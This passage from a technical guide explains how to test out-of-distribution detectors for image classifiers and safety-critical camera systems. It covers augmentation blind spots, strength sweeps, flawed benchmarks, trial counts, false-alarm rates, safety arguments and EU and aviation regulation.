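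The tester first lists the alterations used to train the detector and those used to pretrain any borrowed encoder. The encoder's paper or released code usually gives the latter. If there is no record, it is safest to test the common ones, such as crops, flips, rotation, colour distortion, greyscale, blur and noise.

The list should also include processing steps applied to every input. In *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023) limit the values in each MRI scan to the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles, then rescale them to run from 0 to 1. If a faulty scanner doubled every value, the rescaled scan would be the same, so a detector that reads only rescaled scans could not detect the fault. The tester should therefore alter the raw input and then run the whole system as it runs in use.

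The tester first sets the detector's threshold on unaltered normal pictures, for example at the value that accepts 95% of them. They then apply each alteration to the same held-out pictures at increasing strengths, from barely visible to stronger than anything likely in use. At each strength, the tester records the share of pictures flagged and the task model's accuracy on all the pictures, and plots both on one chart.

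The numbers in the next table are invented. They illustrate possible results of the sweep for a skin classifier when the tester darkens 1,000 photographs in steps.

| Brightness kept | Task model's accuracy | Photographs flagged | Wrong answers accepted, per 1,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 5% | 85 |
| 80% | 90% | 5% | 85 |
| 60% | 86% | 5% | 123 |
| 40% | 71% | 6% | 260 |
| 20% | 48% | 11% | 450 |
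| 10% | 22% | 83% | 120 |

If accuracy must be at least 80%, the dangerous brightness levels are 40% and 20%, where accuracy is well below that but the flag rate has hardly risen. At 40%, the system gives 260 wrong diagnoses per 1,000 photographs without a warning, three times as many as at normal brightness. The rise in the flag rate from 5% to 6% is too small to count as detection, since the sampling error on a 5% rate is about 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 photographs. At 10% brightness, the classifier is nearly useless, but the detector flags most of the photographs.

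A detector may flag images dimmed to 80% brightness no more often than the originals. That is fine if the team wants it to ignore slight darkening, but not if the team wants it to catch a failing sensor.

*Redesigning Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images* (2023) condenses a similar comparison into one metric, Expected Performance Drop. It scores a detector by how much a segmentation model's performance falls on new data when the detector can reject some of it. This removes the need to decide where normal data end, but a single number can't show which strengths cause problems.

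The detector in the invented example would have passed a test run only at full strength. Such tests are common. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026), for example, applies 15 kinds of corruption only at the highest of five strengths and describes this as the standard protocol.

Real detectors can also fail at intermediate strengths. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, tested an out-of-distribution detector for a network that locates objects in photographs. They trained the detector's encoder to group pictures by type of damage, and scored each picture by its distance from the average undamaged picture. They applied 43 alterations at five strengths. These are some of the AUROCs, in per cent.

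| Alteration | Strength 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of corruptions | 88.6 | 89.7 | 89.8 | 95.3 | 97.1 |
| Fog | 98.7 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.2 |
| Brightness | 54.7 | 76.3 | 89.5 | 96.3 | 98.6 |
| Spatter | 55.0 | 60.6 | 87.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Darkening | 48.9 | 49.4 | 50.0 | 50.6 | 98.1 |
| Linear contrast change | 48.2 | 60.0 | 51.2 | 84.4 | 56.9 |

Darkening was undetectable up to strength 4 and almost perfectly detectable at strength 5. Contrast changes didn't become steadily easier to detect as they got stronger, so a tester can't infer how detectable intermediate strengths are from the weakest and strongest changes alone.

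Some of these gaps may be harmless. Among 24 of the alterations, the harder ones to detect tended to reduce the object-locating network's accuracy less (rank correlation of 0.85). The sweep therefore needs the accuracy column.

### Alterations that training left out

Testing a detector on each augmentation used in its training mostly finds invariances that its builders chose. Detectors trained on synthetic anomalies need to be tested on anomalies that were left out of training, because their blind spots are there.

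Vasiliuk and colleagues compared such a detector, which learned to find patches pasted into scans, with a simple method that uses no neural network. The simple method counts how often each intensity occurs in a scan and measures how far this histogram is from those of normal scans. The table gives the share of distorted MRI scans that each detector accepted when its threshold was set to accept 95% of normal scans.

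| Distortion | Trained on pasted patches | Intensity histogram |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, blur or contrast change in one region | 30% | 47% |
| Patient movement | 73% | 0% |
| Spikes in the scanner's raw signal | 88% | 0% |

The first distortion closely resembles what the detector was trained on, so a test limited to that distortion would have favoured it. The detector still did poorly when the movement or the spikes were more severe. Vasiliuk and colleagues also note that no medical imaging process produces the first distortion.

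The list should therefore include several unrelated kinds of change. *TASTE* (2026) adds geometric changes to the usual corruptions for a similar reason. Geometric changes often leave pixel statistics nearly unchanged but act directly on a classifier's invariances, so a detector that does well on noise and blur may still miss them.

Alterations also occur together, and a detector that handles each one alone can fail on a pair. Twelve alterations make 66 pairs, and testing every pair at three strengths of each alteration would take 594 tests. Testing only the pairs that occur together in use makes more sense. Photos taken in a dim room, for example, are often noisy as well as dark, and they can have motion blur because the camera needs a longer exposure.

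Tests should also include altered pictures of unfamiliar classes, since a photograph of a new disease may well be poor. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a large dataset for OOD research, adds noise at five strengths to its test images. Detection generally got worse as the noise increased. Nearest-neighbour distance was an exception, improving at the two highest strengths on the test images least like the normal ones.

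### Shifts recorded in the field

Computer-made alterations let the tester control the strength and know the correct label, but they can be much easier to detect than real ones. In experiments by Becker and colleagues, a detector reached an AUROC of at least 98.7% on artificial fog at every strength, but only 77.4% on real dense fog in one collection of driving scenes and 91.0% in another. Adding artificial weather to the training raised the scores on real dense fog to 81.5% and 97.3%. Without that training, the detector reached 51.3% on real light snow, little better than guessing.

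A detector may do well on one real shift and poorly on another of the same kind. Vasiliuk and colleagues tested their histogram method on scans from new scanners, and it flagged every MRI scan but missed 88% of the CT scans.

The most useful test photographs for the skin classifier would come from phone models, clinics and lighting conditions missing from the training data. Each should be labelled with its device, site and date so that the tester can score each source separately. Real collections usually differ from the training data in several ways at once, so a high score may reflect a difference that nobody intended to test.

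### Telling a new scanner from a tumour

A detector can react strongly to a shift and still fail if the user can't tell what caused the reaction. *The OOD Blind Spot of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Heer, Postels and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a variational autoencoder trained on brain MRI scans of 653 healthy people. This kind of autoencoder keeps its compressed codes close to a standard normal distribution. A high reconstruction error is supposed to indicate disease.

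The test scans came from BraTS, a public collection of scans of patients with brain tumours, made with different scanners and settings. Heer and colleagues divided these into slices with and without a tumour and treated those without as healthy. They compared reconstruction error with several other scores, including WAIC, which trains several networks and lowers the estimated likelihood of an input when they disagree about it.

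| Test | Reconstruction error, AUROC | WAIC, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy slices from other scanners against healthy slices like the training data | 84% | 84% |
| Tumour slices from other scanners against healthy slices like the training data | 92% | 98% |
| Tumour slices against healthy slices from both sources | 72% | 62% |

Much of the apparently excellent tumour detection in the second row came from the change of scanner, since healthy brains also scored as abnormal, as the first row shows. In the third row, where the healthy group includes slices from the other scanners, WAIC falls from 98% to 62%. A team that used the second row to choose between the two scores would pick the one that is worse at finding tumours.

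Matching the intensity histograms of the two collections, a common way to reduce differences between scanners, barely helped. With matching, the AUROC was 85% for healthy slices from other scanners and rose only from 72% to 74% for tumours. Turning the matched tumour scans upside down lowered the tumour AUROC to 59%. Heer and colleagues knew of no public collection with both healthy and diseased brains from the same source, so they couldn't test real tumours without also changing the scanner.

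A strength sweep finds shifts that leave the flag rate flat as they get stronger. It can be extended to catch a second kind of blind spot, in which the detector confuses two causes of a high score, a harmless alteration and a real anomaly. The tester applies the same harmless alteration to normal inputs and to real anomalies, then measures the AUROC between the two altered groups. If the AUROC drops towards 50%, the detector may still flag images, but its flags no longer help to find the anomalies.

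### Classes that look like the normal ones

New classes need a separate test, and the unknown class should resemble the known ones. Yang and colleagues found with facial expressions that a detector can reject unrelated pictures almost perfectly and still miss a similar unknown class.

A tester can remove one known class, retrain the task model and detector without it, and count how many pictures of that class the detector flags. Retraining matters because a network trained on a class has already learned to distinguish it from the others. For the skin classifier, good classes to remove are conditions that dermatologists confuse with one another.

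Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023, *In or Out?*) built NINCO, a test set for ImageNet classifiers with 5,879 pictures from 64 unfamiliar classes. They checked each picture by eye to make sure it showed nothing from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The detector with the best average performance used Mahalanobis distance to score the features of a large pretrained network. With its threshold set to accept 95% of ImageNet pictures, it accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier often mistook for sea lions, so it flagged fur seals less often than ordinary ImageNet pictures. It also accepted 84% of doughnuts, which the classifier confused with bagels.

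The pictures contained the information needed to tell the animals apart. A similar network trained on more labels, including fur seals, identified 92% of the fur seals correctly.

### Averages that hide a blind spot

Suppose a detector catches nine shifts 99% of the time and a tenth 5% of the time. Its average detection rate is (9 × 99 + 5) / 10 = 89.6%. If the tenth shift accounts for 60% of the shifted inputs in use, the detector catches 0.4 × 99 + 0.6 × 5 = 42.6% of them. The average weights every shift equally, but the shifts may not be equally common in a clinic.

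The object-locating network's detector had an AUROC of 88.6% on a mixture of pictures with 19 kinds of mild corruption. Tested on each kind separately, it scored above 98% on 13 of them but near 55% on brightness and spatter. A team whose cameras often overexpose would get much less protection than the 88.6% suggests.

Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend reporting the result for each unfamiliar class and leaving the simplest tests out of the average. They provide 17 sets of artificial images, which they call unit tests, and consider a test failed if the detector accepts more than 10% of its images. Several sets imitate images that a broken or covered camera might produce.

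Many detectors that did well on photographs failed these tests. Mahalanobis distance failed more than one of them on at least 21 of the 26 networks tried. With one pretrained network, it accepted only 2.8% of all single-colour images but every plain black, white or grey one. Even a narrow category such as single-colour images can therefore hide a blind spot, and a broken camera is most likely to send black images.

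For brain scans, Heer and colleagues also tested a score based only on how far the autoencoder's compressed code lies from the standard distribution. Its AUROC was 0% for both handwritten digits and pure noise, meaning it ranked all of them as more normal than the healthy brains. Reconstruction error reached an AUROC of 100% on both. Testing a few obviously unrelated inputs takes little effort and can reveal a score that ranks inputs backwards.

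### Flawed test sets

Public test sets can also mislead because of mistakes in the images themselves. Researchers often tested CIFAR-10 detectors on shrunken copies of two other collections, LSUN (scenes such as rooms and buildings) and ImageNet. Tack and colleagues found that a faulty resizing step had left artificial noise in these copies. To show how much this mattered, they built a score without a neural network:

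s(x) = |TV(x) − average TV of the training images|,

where TV(x) adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. Noisy pictures have a high TV and smooth ones a low TV. The score can't recognise any object, yet it reached an AUROC of 95.7% on the LSUN copies and 90.5% on the ImageNet copies. On new versions made with a correct resizing step, it fell to 44.1% and 52.8%.

Trained detectors also did worse on the corrected sets. On LSUN, a detector that learns to predict rotation dropped from 89.2% to 77.7%, and CSI dropped from 97.5% to 90.3%. The corrected sets contain a new selection of pictures, so the resizing may not explain the whole drop.

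Overlap between the test set and the normal data causes the opposite error, making a detector look worse than it is. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random pictures from each test set commonly used with ImageNet and looked for objects from ImageNet's classes. Excluding unclear cases, they found such objects in 59.5% of the pictures from Places, 41.6% from SSB-hard and 25.6% from Textures, but only 2.5% from a set of iNaturalist plants. Some of the overlap came from related labels, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet, and some was accidental, such as a zebra in a set of striped textures.

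These errors limit how high a detector can score. If 41.6% of a test set is really normal, a perfect detector that accepts 95% of normal pictures will accept about 40% of the set, and its AUROC will be about 79% instead of 100%. Overlap can also change the ranking, because a better model may recognise the orange in the background and be marked wrong for accepting the picture. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the overlapping pictures from one set of species photographs, FPR95 fell by 33 points for Mahalanobis distance but by 26 for the largest class probability. SSB-hard is still in use, as one of the eight test sets in Krumpl and colleagues' comparison of training recipes.

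Rankings can also change with the normal data. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) studied detectors that use image-text matching models without further training, and found that the best detector depended on the normal dataset. A team shouldn't choose a detector from a public ranking unless the ranking used data like the team's own.

Two checks catch most of these problems. One is to look through a few hundred images from each test set. The other is to run a trivial score, such as TV or an intensity histogram, on every test. If the trivial score does as well as the detector, the test doesn't show that the detector can recognise anything subtle. The trivial score may still be worth keeping, since a histogram that detects a new scanner in the test may also detect one in deployment.

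### How many trials each shift needs

A detector that catches all 30 dark photographs in a test may still miss many others. If a detector misses a share p of some shift, the chance that it makes no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so a tester who sees no misses in n trials can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 3/n. With 30 photographs, that limit is 10%. Lowering it to 1% takes 300 trials without a miss, for each shift and at each strength.

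If the detector misses any inputs, the 1% claim needs more trials. With one miss, the limit is about 4.7/n, so the claim needs about 475 trials, and with two misses it needs about 630. Testing many shifts also raises the chance that at least one of the limits is wrong. To be 95% confident in all the limits at once, a tester with 20 shifts and no misses should use 6/n instead of 3/n, which means 600 trials per shift.

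Public test sets are often too small to show that a detector rarely misses a particular kind of image. NINCO has about 92 pictures per class, so even a detector that caught every picture in a class would be shown only to have a miss rate below about 3% for that class. For the 22 photographs with red ink in the study by Anthony and colleagues, the limit would be about 13% at best.

The trials also have to be independent. Three hundred photographs of ten patients are closer to ten trials than to 300, and 400 plain black images that differ only in size and file format amount to little more than one trial. Testing 300 scans from one new scanner can put an upper bound on the miss rate for that scanner, but a bound for new scanners in general requires scans from many of them.

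The 3/n rule also assumes that later inputs come from the same source as the trials. A shift that nobody listed has no trials, so n is zero and the rule gives no limit, however much the listed shifts are tested. Bitterwolf and colleagues chose their 64 classes by judgement because, as they point out, nobody can draw a random sample from everything that might turn up in use. After the builders have frozen the detector, a colleague who hasn't seen the list can propose further shifts. The share the detector catches gives a rough idea of how well it handles unexpected shifts, though it still covers only those that somebody thought of.

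## Using the detector in a safety-critical system

Tests measure how often a detector raises an alarm for each shift. In use, the system also acts on every input that raises no alarm, and the lack of an alarm is stronger evidence against some shifts than others.

Suppose 1% of the photographs that reach a skin classifier come from a faulty camera, and the detector accepts 95% of normal photographs. If it flags 80% of the faulty ones, their share among accepted photographs falls to (0.01 × 0.2) / (0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.95), or about 0.2%. If the fault is in a blind spot, the detector accepts 95% of the faulty photographs too, so their share stays at 1% and screening gives the clinic no information about the fault.

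A team can therefore rely on the detector only for the shifts and strengths it has tested, and needs other safeguards for the rest.

### The argument an assessor checks

The builder of a safety-critical system usually has to give an assessor a safety argument, which is a set of claims and evidence showing that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The builder first states the conditions in which the system may operate, then lists the shifts that could break them. For each shift, the builder gives evidence that the task model handles it or that the detector flags it, or names another safety measure if neither does.

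In aviation, the operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is permitted to operate. Torens and Gupta (2025) give examples such as an altitude range, lighting, rain, snow, fog, a boundary on the map and a time window of 10 am to 2 pm. They call for monitoring these conditions during operation and checking that they match the training distribution.

An input can be unfamiliar even under permitted operating conditions, as when a freshly repainted runway looks strange at noon in clear weather. The detector can also miss a violation of those conditions. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) studies a network that uses a camera to estimate how far an aircraft is from the centre of the runway and how far it has turned. Time of day should not affect either estimate, so a network that ignores it is working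 correctly. But a detector that reads the same features may not react when an aircraft cleared only for daylight lands at night, which a simple clock check would catch.

The table sketches such an argument for an invented landing camera that may operate only in daylight, in clear weather and at listed runways.

| Shift | Test result | Measure that covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Long shadows from a low sun | The task model stays accurate | None needed |
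| Thick fog | Accuracy falls and the detector flags nearly every frame | The detector hands the landing to the pilot |
| Night | Accuracy falls and the detector flags no more than usual | A clock and a light sensor keep the system off |
| Dirty lens | Accuracy falls and the detector flags some frames | A sharpness check on the raw image, and cleaning before flight |
| Unlisted runway | Accuracy unknown | Satellite position, compared with the list |
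| Anything nobody listed | None | Comparison with a separate instrument, and a pilot ready to take over |

The last row matters most, because no test result supports it. Its measures have to work without anyone knowing what has gone wrong, so they can't depend on the image. On the road, a speed limit can be one such measure. A shuttle at 30 km/h has 36% of the kinetic energy it has at 50 km/h, so it does less damage in a collision, whatever the detector missed.

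Simple checks on recorded conditions also have gaps. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that monitoring metadata, such as patients' age and sex, reveals only shifts that affect the recorded attributes. Checks on one condition at a time can also miss unfamiliar combinations. If the training pictures include wet runways by day and dry runways at dusk, a wet runway at dusk passes both the rain check and the light check even if no training picture shows one. Valentin asks whether a detector should flag such a combination when the model handles it well, and proposes leaving random combinations out of training to test this.

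When several measures cover a shift, an assessor can estimate the remaining risk by multiplying the probability of the shift by the probability of each failure that follows. Suppose the lens is dirty on one landing in 200, the detector misses 60% of those landings, the system's estimate is dangerously wrong on 30% of the missed ones, and the sharpness check fails to catch 10% of those. The remaining risk is 0.005 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.00009, or about one landing in 11,000. Each probability has to be estimated only on the cases left by the previous steps. If the sharpness check tends to fail on the same faint smears that the detector misses, its failure rate on those landings could be far above 10%, and the calculated risk would be far too low.

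### False alarms at ten frames a second

A camera that takes 10 frames a second produces 36,000 an hour. The usual threshold, the one used to compute FPR95, flags 5% of normal frames, which comes to 1,800 false alarms an hour, or one every two seconds. No driver or pilot could work with that, so a deployed system needs a threshold that flags far fewer normal frames.

Raising the detector's threshold makes it miss more shifted frames. The table assumes that scores on normal frames follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and that a shift raises the mean to 3.

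| Normal frames flagged | False alarms per hour | Shifted frames flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,800 | 91% |
| 1% | 360 | 75% |
| 0.1% | 36 | 46% |
| 1 in 36,000 | 1 | 15% |

This detector has an FPR95 of 9%, which would be good on most benchmarks, but when its threshold is set to allow one false alarm an hour, it misses 85% of shifted frames. A threshold this strict is also harder to set. By the 3/n rule, showing that the detector flags at most one normal frame in 36,000 takes 108,000 independent normal frames without an alarm. That would be three hours of video if every frame were independent, but it takes much more in practice because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

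False alarms become a more serious problem as the number of inputs grows. A clinic that photographs 40 patients a day would get about two false alarms daily at the 5% threshold, which a clinician could easily review.

Video systems can recover much of the loss by requiring several flagged frames before they raise an alarm. Suppose the detector keeps the 5% threshold, and the system treats each half second as a block of five frames and raises an alarm if at least four are flagged. If errors in the five frames are independent, a normal block triggers an alarm with probability

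5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00003,

which over 7,200 blocks an hour gives one false alarm about every four and a half hours. A block of shifted frames triggers an alarm 94% of the time. The price is a short delay, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres.

Errors on consecutive frames are not independent. If a normal but odd-looking scene, such as the mouth of a tunnel, sets off the detector on one frame, it will probably do so on the next four. If all five frames always agreed, the system would raise 360 false alarms an hour and catch no more than it would with a single frame. The true false alarm rate lies between this figure and the one for independent errors, so a team should measure it by counting separate alarms per hour on long recordings of normal use.

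Checking several frames does not fix a blind spot. If the detector flags 5% of dark frames, the same share as normal frames, a rule that requires four flagged frames out of five triggers an alarm about once every four and a half hours in the dark, as often as it triggers false alarms in daylight. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

In a partial blind spot, averaging over many frames can make a weak signal usable, as it does with batches of images. But 100 frames take ten seconds, during which the car travels about 140 metres. The gain is also smaller than with a batch of separate images, because the frames are not independent. Averaging therefore suits slow faults, such as a failing sensor, better than sudden ones.

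### Monitors in aviation and medicine

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a company that builds camera systems for aircraft, ran a joint project from July 2020 to May 2021. Their report covers out-of-distribution detection and runtime monitoring for a network that detects other aircraft. Engineers have also flight-tested a monitor for an air taxi that uses a camera to detect people on the landing site. The monitor combines several sub-monitors, which watch different operating conditions and detect out-of-distribution images.

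The batch monitor of Roschewitz and colleagues combines tests on the task model's outputs with tests on a separate encoder's features. They evaluated it on public collections of medical images, not in a working hospital, drawing 200 random batches for each setting. When nothing had changed, the monitor raised an alarm about 5% of the time on most collections, as designed. The rate was somewhat higher on mammograms, because small batches can differ by chance in their mix of breast densities.

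The monitor correctly identified 85% of changes in disease prevalence using batches of 500 images, and 95% using batches of 1,000. When the scanner or the patients also changed, it identified both causes 85% of the time with 1,000 images, ranging from 75% for one chest X-ray collection to 100% for retinal photographs.

Naming the wrong cause can do harm. If a disease has become more common, the hospital can adjust the model's probabilities to match, but Roschewitz and colleagues warn that the same adjustment can make the probabilities much less reliable when the real cause is a new scanner. They also cite an earlier comparison on retinal photographs in which feature tests did worse than output tests, so the ranking of the two kinds of test may not hold for a hospital's own images and encoder.

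Batch monitors avoid the many alarms that video produces, but they react slowly. If a scanner develops a fault at a clinic that takes 50 images a day, filling a batch of 500 takes ten days, and by then the task model has processed ten days of images from the faulty scanner. A large hospital that tests a new batch every day should expect about 18 false alarms a year.

### Retesting after a change of recipe

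A new augmentation recipe changes the detector even if the detector's code stays the same. The classifier's accuracy is not a reliable guide to the effect. Among Krumpl and colleagues' ImageNet models, the TorchVision 2 recipe made the classifier more accurate but the detectors much worse, so a release process that checked only the classifier would have approved the new recipe.

Changing the augmentation recipe can make the old threshold wrong without an obvious sign. Suppose a detector scores two independent features, each with mean 0 and variance 1 on normal data, by squared Mahalanobis distance, and flags scores above 5.99. A new recipe halves the values of both features, but the team keeps the old mean and variance. Every score falls to a quarter of its old value, so a normal input is now flagged only if its old score would have been above 24. The flag rate on normal data drops from 5%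 to about one in 160,000. Staff would notice only that false alarms had nearly stopped, and might take this for an improvement.

Recomputing the reference data and the threshold restores the 5% rate, but not the information that the network has learned to discard. The team also has to repeat the strength sweep on every listed shift, using the same test images as before so that the two versions are comparable. With 300 images per shift, the sweep would reveal a fall in the detection rate from 80% to 70%, which is about three standard errors.

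A lower detection rate is sometimes acceptable. Suppose adding strong brightness jitter to training raises the classifier's accuracy on dim photographs from 71% to 88%. Dim photographs can then move from the "flag" list to the "ignore" list, and fewer alarms on them are an improvement. But the same jitter may also stop the detector from flagging images from a failing sensor, which have to stay on the "flag" list however accurately the classifier handles them. The team therefore has to review the lists before it reads the new test results.

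The team can also alter the recipe indirectly by downloading newer pretrained weights, fine-tuning the network on photographs from the field, or changing how the software rescales images before they reach the network. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation regulators, explains that a machine-learning model's behaviour can't be separated from its data and learning process. It lists configuration control, a record of exactly which version of everything is in use, among the evidence regulators should expect. For an OOD detector, that record should include every augmentation with its range and frequency.

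### What rules and standards ask for

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act covers unfamiliar inputs mainly through its robustness duty. Under the European Commission's *Article 15* text, high-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment. They can achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. A recital reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts the system when the system meets certain anomalies or leaves predetermined boundaries.

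An OOD detector that stops a machine or calls a clinician fits this description, but Article 15 does not require one, limit its misses, or mention training augmentation. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that robustness work in machine-learning research tries to limit unwanted changes in a model's outputs under real conditions. Heavy augmentation directly serves that aim. A manufacturer could therefore make its task model more robust while making its detector miss more OOD inputs, and nothing in Article 15 would prompt it to check for this.

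These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them from August 2026 because standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates depend on the kind of system:

- High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification, have to comply from 2 December 2027.
- High-risk systems in products under Annex I, such as medical devices, have to comply from 2 August 2028.
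- Cars, aircraft and, since the July amendment, machinery are in Section B of Annex I. Most of the Act doesn't apply to them directly, and the requirements reach them through the rules for each sector.

Systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Retraining with a new recipe may count as such a change, so a manufacturer should determine whether it does before releasing the new version. The amended regulation also defines a safety component as one whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, or whose failure endangers them. A detector installed to stop dangerous outputs seems to meet that definition, so the manufacturer would need evidence for both the detector and the model it guards.

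EASA's rules for aviation are still proposals. Its current guidance for machine learning, Issue 02 of a concept paper published in March 2024, covers systems that assist or cooperate with people. EASA (2026) consulted until 12 August on Issue 03, which extends the guidance to advanced automation, where there may be no human present. Separately, EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the Act's high-risk requirements. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported plans for a second proposal in 2026, which would apply the framework to each area of aviation.

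EASA's paper for regulators suggests asking whether the validation evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions as well as normal ones, and how the operator will detect data drift and unexpected behaviour after deployment. Both questions bear directly on blind spots, but the paper doesn't mention training augmentation. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA's framework sets objectives without specifying the tools or processes for meeting them, so an assessor who wants to know about augmentation has to ask.

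For road vehicles, ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when a function is inadequate for the situation even though nothing has broken. Manufacturers who follow it look for unknown hazardous scenarios as well as known ones, and an unlisted distribution shift belongs among the unknown ones. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration can authorise a plan for future changes to a medical device in advance. A manufacturer that expects to retrain could include retesting the detector in such a plan.

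### Whether to deploy an imperfect detector

Even a weak detector can add protection as long as every other safeguard stays in place. At the usual threshold, a detector based on classifier confidence missed about four in five of the rare skin conditions in Roy and colleagues' data. At that rate, if ten photographs in a thousand show a rare condition, the detector catches about two of them, and clinicians have to review about 50 others. That extra work may be worthwhile if the disease is a cancer and each review takes a minute.

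Critics of imperfect detectors argue that other safeguards weaken once a detector is in use. EASA notes that people may trust a system's outputs too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. An operator who has seen a detector work for months may pay less attention, and a manager may cut the number of operators.

The table gives a hypothetical example. An alert operator working alone misses 30% of dangerous inputs, and one who relies on the detector misses 70%. The detector catches 90% of inputs from one kind of shift but only 5% from another, its blind spot. Its errors are independent of the operator's.

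| Arrangement | Missed, shift the detector catches well | Missed, blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Alert operator alone | 30% | 30% |
| Detector and alert operator | 3% | 28.5% |
| Detector and relaxed operator | 7% | 66.5% |

With a relaxed operator, the detector makes the system safer against the first shift but more than twice as dangerous in the blind spot. Overall, the system is less safe than the operator alone if more than about 39% of dangerous inputs fall in the blind spot. A builder who doesn't know the blind spots can't tell whether adding the detector makes the system safer or more dangerous.

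Test results can create the same false confidence. Yang and colleagues prove that no real-world dataset can rule out unfamiliar classes that closely overlap the normal inputs. A near-perfect AUROC against an unrelated dataset is therefore a poor reason to remove a human check.

In its safety argument, the team should rely on the detector only for shifts where tests have measured its detection rate at the threshold in use. For all other shifts, the team should assume that it detects nothing, and should not relax any other safeguard because the detector is there. If the system is acceptably safe under that assumption, the detector is worth adding. If the system is safe only when the detector also catches untested shifts, the team needs another safeguard or narrower operating conditions.

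The operator's display should list the checks the detector has run, such as fog, exposure and lens sharpness, so that a pilot or clinician can see which problems they still have to look for themselves. A green light marked "image normal" encourages them to trust the detector in its blind spots.
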